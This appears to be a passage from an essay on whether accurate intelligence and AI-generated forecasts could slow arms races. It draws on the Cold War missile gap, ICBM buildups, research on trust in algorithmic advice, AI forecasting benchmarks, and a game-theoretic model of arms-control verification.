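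Khrushchev encouraged such fears. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history. That August a panel of outside experts noticed that the Soviets had carried out only 25 test flights, rather than the 30 to 40 it had expected, and concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. The next official forecast, in February 1960, was lower but still far too high. The table compares it with the numbers analysts later established.

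| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Official forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The analysts estimated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, but they had found no trace of such an effort. By April 1960 they had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. But the U-2 spy plane had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, so the missiles could have been somewhere else. On 1 May the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile bases, and the flights over Soviet territory ended.

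With so little evidence, each agency relied on its own assumptions. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, an August 1960 estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records how far their forecasts for mid-1963 differed. The Army and Navy favoured a forecast of 200 launchers, the director of the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes, which they say served the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat because it ran the American bombers and ICBMs.

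### The estimate of September 1961

That same month, a satellite from the secret Corona programme took the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. They contained no direct evidence of deployed ICBMs, but the next mission, in December, photographed a launch site. Pictures from June and July 1961 showed two missile complexes. Meanwhile Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax.

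On 21 September 1961 a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered the count of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. It explained that the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers and that Soviet leaders were waiting for a better one. It also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the eventual number was 91. The Air Force still disagreed and expected about 250.

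The estimate was much less reassuring about later years. According to the estimate, Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable and could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. At that rate, they would have had between 475 and 725 by mid-1967. The estimate gave no figure beyond mid-1963, partly because there was a good chance that the Soviet leaders had not yet made up their minds.

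### Two buildups

The next table shows what both countries built. The American figures for 1961 come from an October 1961 speech by Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric, quoted on Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. The American figures for about 1965 come from The New Republic. The Soviet figures for 1965 and 1967 come from Wohlstetter's *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), and the Soviet figure for 1972 comes from an American intelligence estimate on The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents.

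| | American ICBMs | American submarine missiles | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Dozens | 96 | 4 |
| About 1965 | 854 | 416 | About 200 |
| Autumn 1967 | 1,054 | 656 | 720 |
| Autumn 1972 | 1,054 | 656 | 1,527 |

Most of the American ICBMs were Minutemen, which sat in protected underground silos. The buildup began before the September estimate appeared and continued without pause afterward. In December 1963, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told NATO that the number of nuclear warheads on alert had more than doubled in 24 months, according to a text reproduced by History in Pieces (1963).

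The Soviet buildup came later and was steeper. In the year to October 1967, the number of Soviet ICBM launchers rose from 340 to 720. By October 1972 the Soviets had 2,043 long-range missile launchers, including 516 on submarines, while the Americans had 1,710.

### Why the United States kept building

John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president in 1960 on the charge that the Eisenhower administration had allowed a missile gap to open. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, a research institute, McNamara recalled that it took him about three weeks in office to learn that the charge was false. He told reporters, which greatly embarrassed the new administration. Kennedy had promised more missiles and could not easily cancel them. This helps explain his first budgets, but it does not explain well why the force was still growing in 1967, nearly four years after his death.

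Bargaining within the government probably influenced the final number. General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, pressed for some 10,000 Minutemen, according to a popular history by Gresham. At the other extreme, Shapley's biography of McNamara, *Promise and Power*, describes a study that found 200 submarine-launched Polaris missiles would be enough to deter the Soviet Union. McNamara's advisers from RAND wanted more. Knowing the size of the Soviet force could not settle this argument, because people disagreed about what American missiles were for. Destroying Soviet cities in retaliation required a few hundred missiles at most, however many the Soviets had, while destroying Soviet missiles before they could be launched required more American missiles as the Soviets built more.

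The military also used intelligence selectively. In the mid-1960s American analysts could not tell whether a Soviet defensive system called Tallinn was meant to stop aircraft or missiles. According to a summary by the Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, cited it as a reason to build an American missile defence. Later evidence showed that Tallinn was weak, which did real damage to their case. The government decided to build a smaller defence anyway and justified it by the threat from China. In a memorandum to President Johnson (1967), his adviser Walt Rostow noted that this system could also help protect Minuteman from a Soviet attack.

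A wish for superiority is another possible cause. According to a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents (2021), neither superpower wanted to be inferior and both sought an advantage. McNamara had regularly told the public that the United States had three or four times as many missiles as the Soviet Union and would keep that lead, according to the press report *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*. But the United States stopped adding launchers after 1967 and let the Soviet Union pass it, which a government determined to stay ahead in numbers would not have done.

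McNamara explained the buildup in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), arguing that a defense secretary has to plan for a "worst plausible case". In 1961 the Soviets had few missiles but enough industry to build many, and nobody could be certain that they would not. He said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had more accurate information about planned Soviet forces.

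This is the best explanation of why the September estimate made so little difference. The estimate corrected the number of Soviet missiles in 1961, but McNamara was buying a force for the late 1960s. The explanation also fits his later practice. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson, he predicted that the Soviets would have 600 to 700 launchers in fiscal year 1968, although the intelligence agencies had predicted at most 582. But caution is also the most respectable reason a defense secretary can give for buying too many missiles. It explains why McNamara wanted a margin of safety, but not why he bought 1,000 Minutemen instead of 600.

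### Why the Soviet Union caught up

Khrushchev had gained influence abroad from missiles he did not have, and the new intelligence ended the bluff. Four days after the September estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop published its main finding in The Washington Post. On 21 October Gilpatric announced that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with forces "as great as—perhaps greater than" those the Soviets could attack with.

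A year later Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. The September estimate had put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them aimed at Europe. Such missiles could reach American cities from Cuba, so Khrushchev could partly make up for his lack of ICBMs without waiting for new ones. He also wanted to protect Castro's government, so the exposure of Soviet weakness was probably only one of his reasons. The Soviet Union still lagged in ICBMs after it removed the missiles to end the crisis.

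Skeptics could cite this as a case of accurate information making a rival more dangerous. The timing supports them on Cuba, but less well on the long buildup. According to the September estimate, the Soviets had begun urgent work on a second generation of ICBMs in about 1958, and they were already building launch sites for them when Gilpatric spoke. The steepest growth began several years after his speech. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* stresses Khrushchev's overthrow in 1964. He had kept military spending fairly stable by cutting conventional forces to pay for missiles. The leaders who overthrew him expanded both, and American analysts failed to recognize how much the new leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers.

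Those numbers were much larger because of the American buildup. The September estimate had warned that Soviet goals would increasingly depend on how many protected missile sites the United States built. By 1965 the new Soviet leaders had seen their country's weakness made public, had watched Khrushchev back down over Cuba, and faced more than 800 American ICBMs. Any of these could have persuaded them to build more missiles, and the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

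### Would better forecasts have meant fewer missiles?

McNamara's claim about better information concerns Soviet plans, and in 1961 many of those plans probably did not exist. A perfect spy in Khrushchev's office could not have reported what Leonid Brezhnev would decide after 1964. If the spy had reported that Khrushchev intended to build only a modest force, and the United States had built fewer missiles as a result, Brezhnev might have wanted fewer too, or he might have used the opportunity to take the lead. McNamara's claim requires the first response to be more likely, which he could not have known.

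Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, attacked a broader version of the claim, that Americans always overestimated the Soviet threat and so were racing against themselves. He collected 51 predictions of future Soviet missile and bomber numbers that American defense secretaries had made between 1962 and 1971. The midpoint of the predicted range was too high in only 2 cases, and the top of the range exceeded the actual number in only 9. On average, the midpoint for ICBMs was two-thirds of the number that the Soviets deployed. The error was larger for ICBMs that were not yet in place or under construction when the predictions were made. The Soviets added three times as many of these as the midpoints implied.

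Even with extra caution, McNamara's forecast of 600 to 700 Soviet launchers for fiscal year 1968 was too low. The Soviets already had 720 in October 1967. Wohlstetter thought officials had overcorrected after the embarrassment of the missile gap. They also assumed the Soviets would be satisfied with enough missiles to destroy American cities, as many Americans thought their own country should be.

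An article in The New York Review of Books objects that the Soviet threat rarely exceeded the official worst case, and that pessimists in Washington treated the worst case as the likely one. That describes the late 1950s well but does not fit Wohlstetter's figures for the 1960s. The CIA's own history supports Wohlstetter, concluding that American analysts underestimated Soviet ICBM deployments in the 1960s by about as much as they had overestimated them in the 1950s.

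Wohlstetter's evidence weakens both sides of the argument about information. Exaggerated forecasts of Soviet numbers cannot have sustained the American buildup after 1962, because the forecasts were usually too low. Accurate forecasts would usually have been higher, and might have made the race worse. McNamara would have learned from a correct forecast in 1965 that the Soviets would overtake the United States within a few years, and Congress would probably have demanded more missiles. Wohlstetter himself denied that a higher estimate must lead to a larger force, since a government may give up a programme that looks futile. He also noted that American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply from its level of 1956 to 1961. The United States was adding missiles during part of this decline, but it was not in an ever-accelerating spiral.

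Satellites made it much easier to count launchers, but both sides could still improve the missiles inside them. At the end of 1966, the United States planned major improvements to its missiles while keeping their number level, according to a State Department analysis in the National Security Archive. An American study in the same archive warned that reliable information about such changes was inherently harder to obtain. That warning proved correct in the 1970s, when American planners feared that Soviet ICBMs could destroy most of the Minuteman force in its silos. Podvig (2008) found in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the planners had seriously overestimated what the Soviet missiles could do.

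### From satellite photographs to a treaty

The strongest evidence for the hopeful side came later. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed a freeze on the number and characteristics of long-range missiles and bombers, but the Soviet Union refused. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

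Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the different outcomes to better satellites. By 1972 each side could count the other's fixed silos from space well enough to catch significant cheating, without admitting inspectors, who might have learned military secrets. On this account, the information made it possible to agree on a limit.

The military balance had also changed. A freeze in the mid-1960s would have left the Soviet Union with about 200 ICBMs against more than 850 American ones, and the Americans also had hundreds of missiles on submarines. By 1972 the Soviets had more launchers than the Americans. They had good reason to reject the first freeze and accept the second even if the quality of satellite photographs had never changed. Coe and Vaynman reply to such arguments that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it as cheaply as possible,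 so some deal ought to exist. But the Soviets would have had to be compensated for accepting permanent inferiority, and nobody offered that.

The agreement therefore probably required both rough parity and good satellites. The Soviets would have had little reason to sign without parity, and verification without satellites would have required inspections that neither side wanted. This supports the moderate skeptical thesis that verification helps once both sides prefer restraint. Because the agreement relied on satellites, it capped launchers, which each side could count in photographs, but not warheads, and both countries went on to put several warheads on each missile.

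Satellites may also have reduced the risk of war while the buildup continued. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied high-casualty disputes between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010. A pair was significantly less likely to have such a dispute if either the potential attacker or its target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was strongest if both did. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, they explain that satellites make surprise attacks harder.

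Countries with satellites tend to be rich and powerful, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the satellites. An attacker may also go ahead without the advantage of surprise. An article on the political science site Good Authority applied the finding to Ukraine and observed that Russia could not seize much more of the country covertly. Satellites showed Russian forces gathering on the border, and Russia still invaded in February 2022. Even if the finding is right, it concerns fighting, not the size of arsenals. The superpowers avoided a direct war in the 1960s while adding thousands of missiles.

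The satellites helped to correct the American estimate about 13 months after the first usable photographs, but almost 12 years passed before they helped to limit either country's missiles. By then the two countries had together added roughly 3,500 launchers. The information was still of some use despite the delay, because silos do not move and, by Wohlstetter's account, the Soviets needed about a year and a half to finish one. An AI race may leave much less time to act on information, because leads have so far lasted months.

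## Why leaders may not adopt, believe or act on AI-generated assessments

An accurate assessment of an AI race has no effect unless a government uses it. Officials have to adopt the tool that produces it, and leaders have to believe the result and act on it. If these three steps were independent and each had an even chance of success, one assessment in eight would influence a government's decision. In practice the steps affect each other, since a president who wanted such assessments could order agencies to produce them and would probably be readier to believe them. But slowing a race usually takes two governments, and both would have to complete all three steps.

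### Adopting the tool

Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argues that the US federal government is falling behind private companies in using AI. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. It blames slow purchasing rules, old computer systems, sensitive data and a shortage of technical staff. Officials also gain little if a new tool works and risk blame if it fails. If AI progress speeds up, an agency that always runs two years behind will face a growing gap in what its tools can do. These figures date from April 2025, and there were already signs of change, as civilian agencies had more than doubled their reported AI uses between 2023 and 2024.

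Secrecy makes it harder for intelligence agencies to adopt AI-generated assessments. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the "need to know" rule, which limits each analyst to the secrets that a task requires, divides the work into narrow subjects. An AI system that estimated China's progress might need to combine chip export records, satellite pictures and intercepted messages, which the rule is meant to keep apart.

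American intelligence agencies have already neglected accurate forecasts made by people. In 2010 they opened a prediction market on their classified network. Officials traded points on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date, and the prices served as estimates of probability. Some 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts, which proved more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports. Yet one official estimated that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports before its funding ran out in 2020.

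A parallel programme paid teams of researchers to find better ways of combining many people's forecasts. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained its forecasters, had them work in groups and gave extra weight to the best, whom it called superforecasters. Its forecasts were more accurate than the market's. The agencies used its training material but apparently never put its forecasts into a finished report.

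For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals about what went wrong with the prediction market. Sixty per cent pointed to bureaucratic politics, 56 per cent to decision-makers' lack of interest and 48 per cent to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 per cent mentioned difficulty of use, and 8 per cent mentioned a lack of transparency. No agency was responsible for putting the forecasts to use. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the most authoritative intelligence estimates, took over the market but then returned it to the research agency that had helped create it. That agency's leaders did not think running a permanent system was their job. The market also gave junior analysts the same weight as senior ones, and one analyst had assumed that the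 participants were bored colleagues without real work to do. Some analysts may have feared a record of their mistakes.

The percentages are only a rough guide, because the sample was small, many interviewees had links to forecasting projects, and the researchers inferred the obstacles largely from answers about how to make future programmes last. But few of the obstacles were faults in the forecasts, so a more accurate AI system would probably face most of them too. Its one advantage might be that it can give the reasoning behind a probability. The market did not supply this, and one interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without it.

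Many interviewees thought that one champion, if senior enough, could overcome these problems. Sixty per cent also favoured requiring analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement, although others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. A government can remove this obstacle without its rival's help, which makes it much easier to overcome than a commitment problem. One interviewee thought that agencies usually look for new sources only after a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001. Forethought warns that agencies that adopt AI in a crisis may skip testing and security, so a government that ignored AI for years could suddenly rely on it too much.

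Governments also have good reasons to distrust the companies that supply the AI. Forethought worries that these companies could use their position to influence policy, and that officials could come to rely on systems that someone has subtly shaped to advance an agenda. The companies that build the best systems are also in the race. A company that wants chip subsidies and light regulation benefits if its model's assessments put China close behind, and officials would find it hard to tell whether those assessments were biased or right.

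Distrust would be greater between rivals. Beijing has little reason to accept a warning from an American model, and Washington would feel the same about a Chinese one. Each could build its own, but the two governments might then hold conflicting estimates with equal confidence. Samotin and colleagues' interviewees unanimously supported inviting allies to contribute forecasts, and one suggested that a non-governmental host would make this easier. But a joint forecast with an adversary would be much harder to protect from manipulation.

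### Believing the assessment

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines how leaders judge an adversary's long-term intentions, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from 1930s Britain and the Carter and Reagan administrations. Intelligence agencies mostly inferred an adversary's intentions from its weapons. Leaders paid more attention to the adversary's behaviour and to their own impressions of the people they had met, and they interpreted both through their existing beliefs.

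Neville Chamberlain met Adolf Hitler three times in September 1938 and came away believing that Hitler would keep his word. That winter, intelligence reports indicated that Hitler was seriously considering an attack in the west. Most of the cabinet began to doubt that Hitler's aims were limited, but Chamberlain preferred the reassurances of his ambassador in Berlin, who also relied on Hitler's personal promises. Chamberlain changed his mind only in March 1939, when Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia.

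In April 1938, Britain's military chiefs estimated from counts of German weapons that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. An AI system trained to extrapolate from the same counts might have repeated their mistake.

Ronald Reagan also trusted his impressions, and he saw that Soviet policy had changed before his intelligence agencies did. He met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits between 1985 and 1988 and came to consider him a friend. By mid-1988 Reagan believed that Soviet intentions had fundamentally changed, partly because of these meetings and partly because Gorbachev had begun to withdraw troops from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. American intelligence estimates treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics until mid-1989. None of this evidence persuaded Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense until 1987, even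 after he left office.

Yarhi-Milo's evidence suggests that leaders would be reluctant to let a probability from an AI system override their own impressions from face-to-face meetings, though she does not try to establish who judged correctly. Intelligence officials may not challenge those impressions either. Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA under President Carter, recalled that he had never met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, so if Carter read Brezhnev differently, Turner had to allow that Carter might be right. But these cases concern leaders' judgments of intentions. Leaders have no comparable personal experience of whether a training run will produce an uncontrollable model, and may defer more readily to others on that. They can also question an AI system directly, which might make its assessment more vivid than a written report.

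Joseph Stalin rejected unusually specific warnings of the German invasion. On 16 June 1941, Soviet intelligence officers in Berlin reported that Hitler had made a final decision to attack on 22 June. Pavel Fitin, who ran Soviet foreign intelligence, recalls in his memoir *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (Espionage History Archive, 2015) that he believed the report because he knew the informant well. Stalin, who summoned Fitin the next day, wrote on the report that the source was spreading disinformation. Germany attacked on 22 June, as the report had predicted.

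More evidence may not persuade leaders who think its source wants to manipulate them. Publishers Weekly's *What Stalin Knew* reviews a book by David Murphy, a former CIA specialist on the Soviet Union, who argues that Stalin had nearly all the relevant facts months before Germany invaded. Soviet spies inside the German government described the invasion plans, agents in Eastern Europe saw millions of soldiers moving east, and Britain and the United States sent warnings. Stalin had some reason for suspicion, though this does not excuse his failure to prepare. Britain was fighting Germany and would have gained if the Soviet Union had joined the war, and earlier warnings had named dates that passed without an attack. A Chinese leader could similarly doubt an American forecast that racing to build AI is too dangerous, because the United States would benefit if only China slowed down.

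More recently, President Trump publicly dismissed the testimony of his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard. On 25 March 2025 she told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorized one. FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* reports that on 17 June Trump called Iran "very close" to having a weapon. When reporters reminded him of Gabbard's testimony, he answered, "I don't care what she said" (AP, 2025). American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites within a week.

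Trump's and Gabbard's statements did not strictly contradict each other, though Trump appeared simply to disbelieve her. Gabbard had described what Iran was doing and what its leader had decided, while Trump was describing how soon Iran could have a bomb. Iran had enriched uranium to higher levels, so it could have been close to a weapon without building one. Gabbard later said that she and Trump were saying "the same thing". Presidents also have grounds for doubting their agencies, which wrongly judged before the 2003 war that Iraq had banned weapons. The episode shows that a president can disregard an official assessment with few immediate consequences, but it does not show that accepting the assessment would have changed his decision.

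### Experiments on advice from machines

Psychologists have found that people sometimes reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that they should rely on it (algorithm aversion), and sometimes rely on a machine more than its performance justifies (automation bias). Skeptics usually stress algorithm aversion, but either tendency could stop a good assessment from calming a race. A leader who distrusts algorithms may reject the assessment, while one who trusts machines too much will also believe a false alarm.

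*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own forces or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

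Overall, people changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the researchers' statistical model predicts people would switch after advice from an AI, depending on their background in the subject.

| Type of AI background | Lowest level | Level with most switching | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

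People with a little background were the most easily swayed, perhaps because they were impressed by the AI but knew too little to see its limits. Many senior officials may fit this description. More background seemed to improve judgment. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background increased.

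The experiment counts against the idea that people simply refuse to take security advice from machines. When the adviser was still being tested, participants were more willing to change their answer for an AI than for a human, although they preferred the human when both had been extensively tested. But the task was to identify an aircraft in seconds, which is a junior operator's job. Horowitz and Kahn chose it partly because they saw no reason to expect the public to do it differently from soldiers. A president deciding whether to halt a national AI programme has more time, more advisers and much more to lose.

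People may be warier of AI advice when the stakes are higher. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, but explanations of the system's advice reduced this aversion. In experiments published in 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency among laypeople, who followed advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The researchers named this algorithm appreciation. But experienced professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and this made them less accurate.

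Other researchers worry more about excessive trust in automated systems. A policy report from the Australian National University (2025) lists this automation bias among the dangers of using AI in decisions to go to war. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents with cars, aircraft and air defences, and warns that the bias can lead even knowledgeable people into obvious errors. In 2003, for example, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Most of this evidence concerns operators who had to decide quickly, so it is a poor guide to how leaders would treat a strategic forecast, although a crisis could put them under similar time pressure.

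### What a track record can prove

Good results might persuade people who distrust AI forecasts, and in 2026 the results became very good. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Their lead shrank to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26, a statistical tie, by summer. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

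The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result that July. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one ranked above them on questions from prediction sites, which often require judgment about unusual events. The comparison is less direct than Wilson's because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those.

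Not all AI systems are this good. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 systems scored 12 points per question worse than the professionals. A government therefore needs track records to choose a system as well as to decide whether to trust one.

Some people do change their minds when they see such results. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), he says that they have come close, and notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest that August. Unlike most leaders, however, he follows such contests closely and works with an AI forecasting company.

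The other evidence suggests that a good record has a limited effect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the switching rate by only 1.7 percentage points, and it made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general. However, the description was only a sentence about testing, and a long list of correct forecasts might have had a larger effect. The intelligence agencies' prediction market had such a list, but nearly half of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees thought that too few people knew how well forecasting platforms performed. One expected that a few stories about accurate forecasts that had affected senior policymakers' decisions would win over more analysts than any rigorous study of accuracy.

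A system's forecasting record can also show very little about how well it predicts the rare events that matter most in an AI race. Suppose a system gives each of 20 unrelated events a 10 per cent chance. If it is right, about two will happen, and if the true chance is 5 per cent, about one will. Twenty results could not reliably show that the system's estimate was twice the true chance, and no government will be able to check a forecast of human extinction against even one result. Success on ordinary political questions is some evidence of good judgment, but a skeptical leader can reasonably ask whether that judgment extends to these rare events.

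Forecasts of a policy's effects are also hard to test. Nobody can score a forecast of what would happen if a country halted its largest training runs for a year unless the country actually does so. Yet these are the forecasts leaders most need. A track record is more useful for questions that events will soon settle, such as whether a rival will finish a data centre by June or release a model with a certain ability by December. Accurate answers to those questions could help governments monitor an agreement, even if they still disagreed about the risk of catastrophe.

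### Acting on it

A leader who fully believes a forecast may still have an incentive to race when the country would be better off pausing. Suppose racing for another year carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and pausing carries a 30 per cent chance that the rival takes the lead. For the country, a catastrophe is worth −100 and losing the lead −10. Racing is then worth −5 and pausing −3, so the country should pause. But the leader also cares about staying in office and being well remembered. Losing the lead would bring immediate blame, so it is worth −10 to the leader as well. A catastrophe is worth only −30, because a leader can lose office only once and the disaster may come under a successor. For the leader, racing is therefore worth −1.5 and pausing −3, so the leader does better by racing.

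Suppose a country should pause AI development once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 3 per cent, but its leader will pause only once it exceeds 10 per cent. If a perfect forecast raised the estimate from 2 to 5 per cent, the country should then pause, but the leader still would not. The prospect of credit for a successful pause does little to lower the leader's threshold, because voters cannot see a catastrophe that did not happen.

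Past commitments to voters can have a similar effect. Kennedy's campaign promise of more missiles, for example, was hard to drop even after the supposed missile gap turned out not to exist.

Publishing the forecast might bring the leader's interests closer to the country's. If voters knew the government had ignored a clear warning, the leader might expect twice as much blame after a catastrophe. A catastrophe would then be worth −60 to the leader instead of −30, and the leader would pause once the risk exceeded 5 per cent instead of 10. But the prospect of more blame also gives leaders a reason to keep the forecast secret or never ask for it, much as some analysts feared a record of their errors. A legislature or an independent agency could commission the forecast instead, at least in a democracy.

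Decision-makers may also find a forecast accurate but irrelevant. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees argued that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 per cent. A leader who would pause at a 10 per cent risk would pause in either case, but the difference would be decisive for one who would pause only at 30. Samotin and colleagues also cite experimental evidence that even finer differences can influence national security professionals. A forecast is most likely to change a decision when a leader is already close to choosing differently, and it cannot make a leader want to avoid a race. For a leader who does want to pause, it may be most useful as political cover if the gamble fails.

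## Inspection that reveals too much

Even if two governments want restraint and believe the same forecasts, each has to check that the other is complying. The sixth premise of the skeptical case is that the access that would prove compliance may also show an enemy where to strike. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and have modeled it mathematically. Their model helps explain why arms control agreements are so rare, but it also contains the best theoretical argument against the strong skeptical thesis.

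### A floor and a ceiling on monitoring

In the model, state B can arm in secret and state A wants to prevent this. In every period they divide something worth 1, and each values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, so the whole dispute is worth 1/(1 − δ). Each attempt to arm costs B *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success would raise what B could expect from a conflict to *W*. A conflict, which may be a war or an arms race, always destroys some of the value in dispute, so both sides can gain from a deal in which A makes concessions as long as it does not catch B arming.

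Suppose A detects a failed attempt with probability τ. (A successful one soon becomes obvious, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining.) B will keep the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*,

where *S* is the value that the deal saves and *V* is what B gets if the deal collapses. The left side is the reward that B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Cheating becomes less attractive as τ rises, so the inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring, the transparency requirement. If A's own satellites and spies reach this floor, the deal needs no inspectors.

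If they fall short, B has to open its territory. Inspectors raise τ, but they may also notice where B keeps its air defences or which of its officers are disloyal. What A could get from a conflict, *W*ₐ, then rises with τ. A deal with inspections therefore has to satisfy a second condition:

1 + δ*W*ₐ(τ) − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V*₀] ≤ 1/(1 − δ),

where *V*₀ is what B gets without a deal. The left side adds together the present period, A's best alternative (attacking while B is open) and B's best alternative (expelling the inspectors and arming openly). If the total exceeds the value of the whole dispute, no division can satisfy both sides. This security requirement puts a ceiling on τ, and a deal with inspections exists only if the floor lies below the ceiling.

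For example, suppose δ is 0.9, which makes the dispute worth 10. A conflict now would give 6 to A and 3 to B, while an armed B could get 8.5. An attempt to arm subtracts 0.1 from B's payoff and succeeds one time in ten, and A's own intelligence detects 10 per cent of failed attempts. The table shows what happens if each additional 10 percentage points of detection moves the amount in the first column from B's conflict payoff to A's.

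| Shift from B to A | Floor on detection | Ceiling on detection | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | None | Yes |
| 0.1 | 41% | 66% | Yes |
| 0.3 | 51% | 29% | No |

In the last row, A needs to catch at least 51 per cent of attempts to cheat, but B cannot safely allow more than 29 per cent. A's minimum rises with the damage because a stronger A will concede less, so B has less to lose by cheating.

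### If inspectors learned nothing else

The first row illustrates Coe and Vaynman's Corollary 2. If inspections reveal only whether B is complying, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Raising an armed B's payoff from 8.5 to 9.5 raises the floor from 38 to 49 per cent, but monitoring never has to be perfect. With perfect monitoring, a cheating B would do no better than without a deal, since it would arm just as fast and A would respond just as slowly. Both sides prefer the deal because it spares them the losses from arming and conflict.

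This result contradicts the strong thesis that information and verification do not help end races, because two states with opposed interests and no trust in each other can stop arming once each can see enough of what the other is doing. It is also hard to reconcile with the moderate thesis, because A's response to a breach need not be quick or effective.

Skeptics can reply that the model's assumptions may not hold for AI. The model treats arming as a pure cost, but a company that trains a larger AI system expects to sell it. If racing brings both countries more than it costs them, a deal saves nothing and they are in a deadlock. The model also assumes that the stakes are divisible, that each government acts as a single actor, and that each knows the other's payoffs and is unsure only whether the other is secretly arming. It further assumes that inspectors cost nothing and never raise a false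 alarm, though Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would only make a deal harder to sustain.

The most doubtful assumption for AI is that each attempt brings only modest progress. If an attempt in the example had a one in two chance of success instead of one in ten, B would cheat even if A were certain to detect it. A state that expected a sudden breakthrough might reason the same way.

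### Warships, armies and aircraft

The years between the world wars are a good test of the model, because the same governments agreed to limit some weapons and not others. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build in yards that spies and journalists could watch, and the British Admiralty thought only small violations would escape notice. The treaties held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon them.

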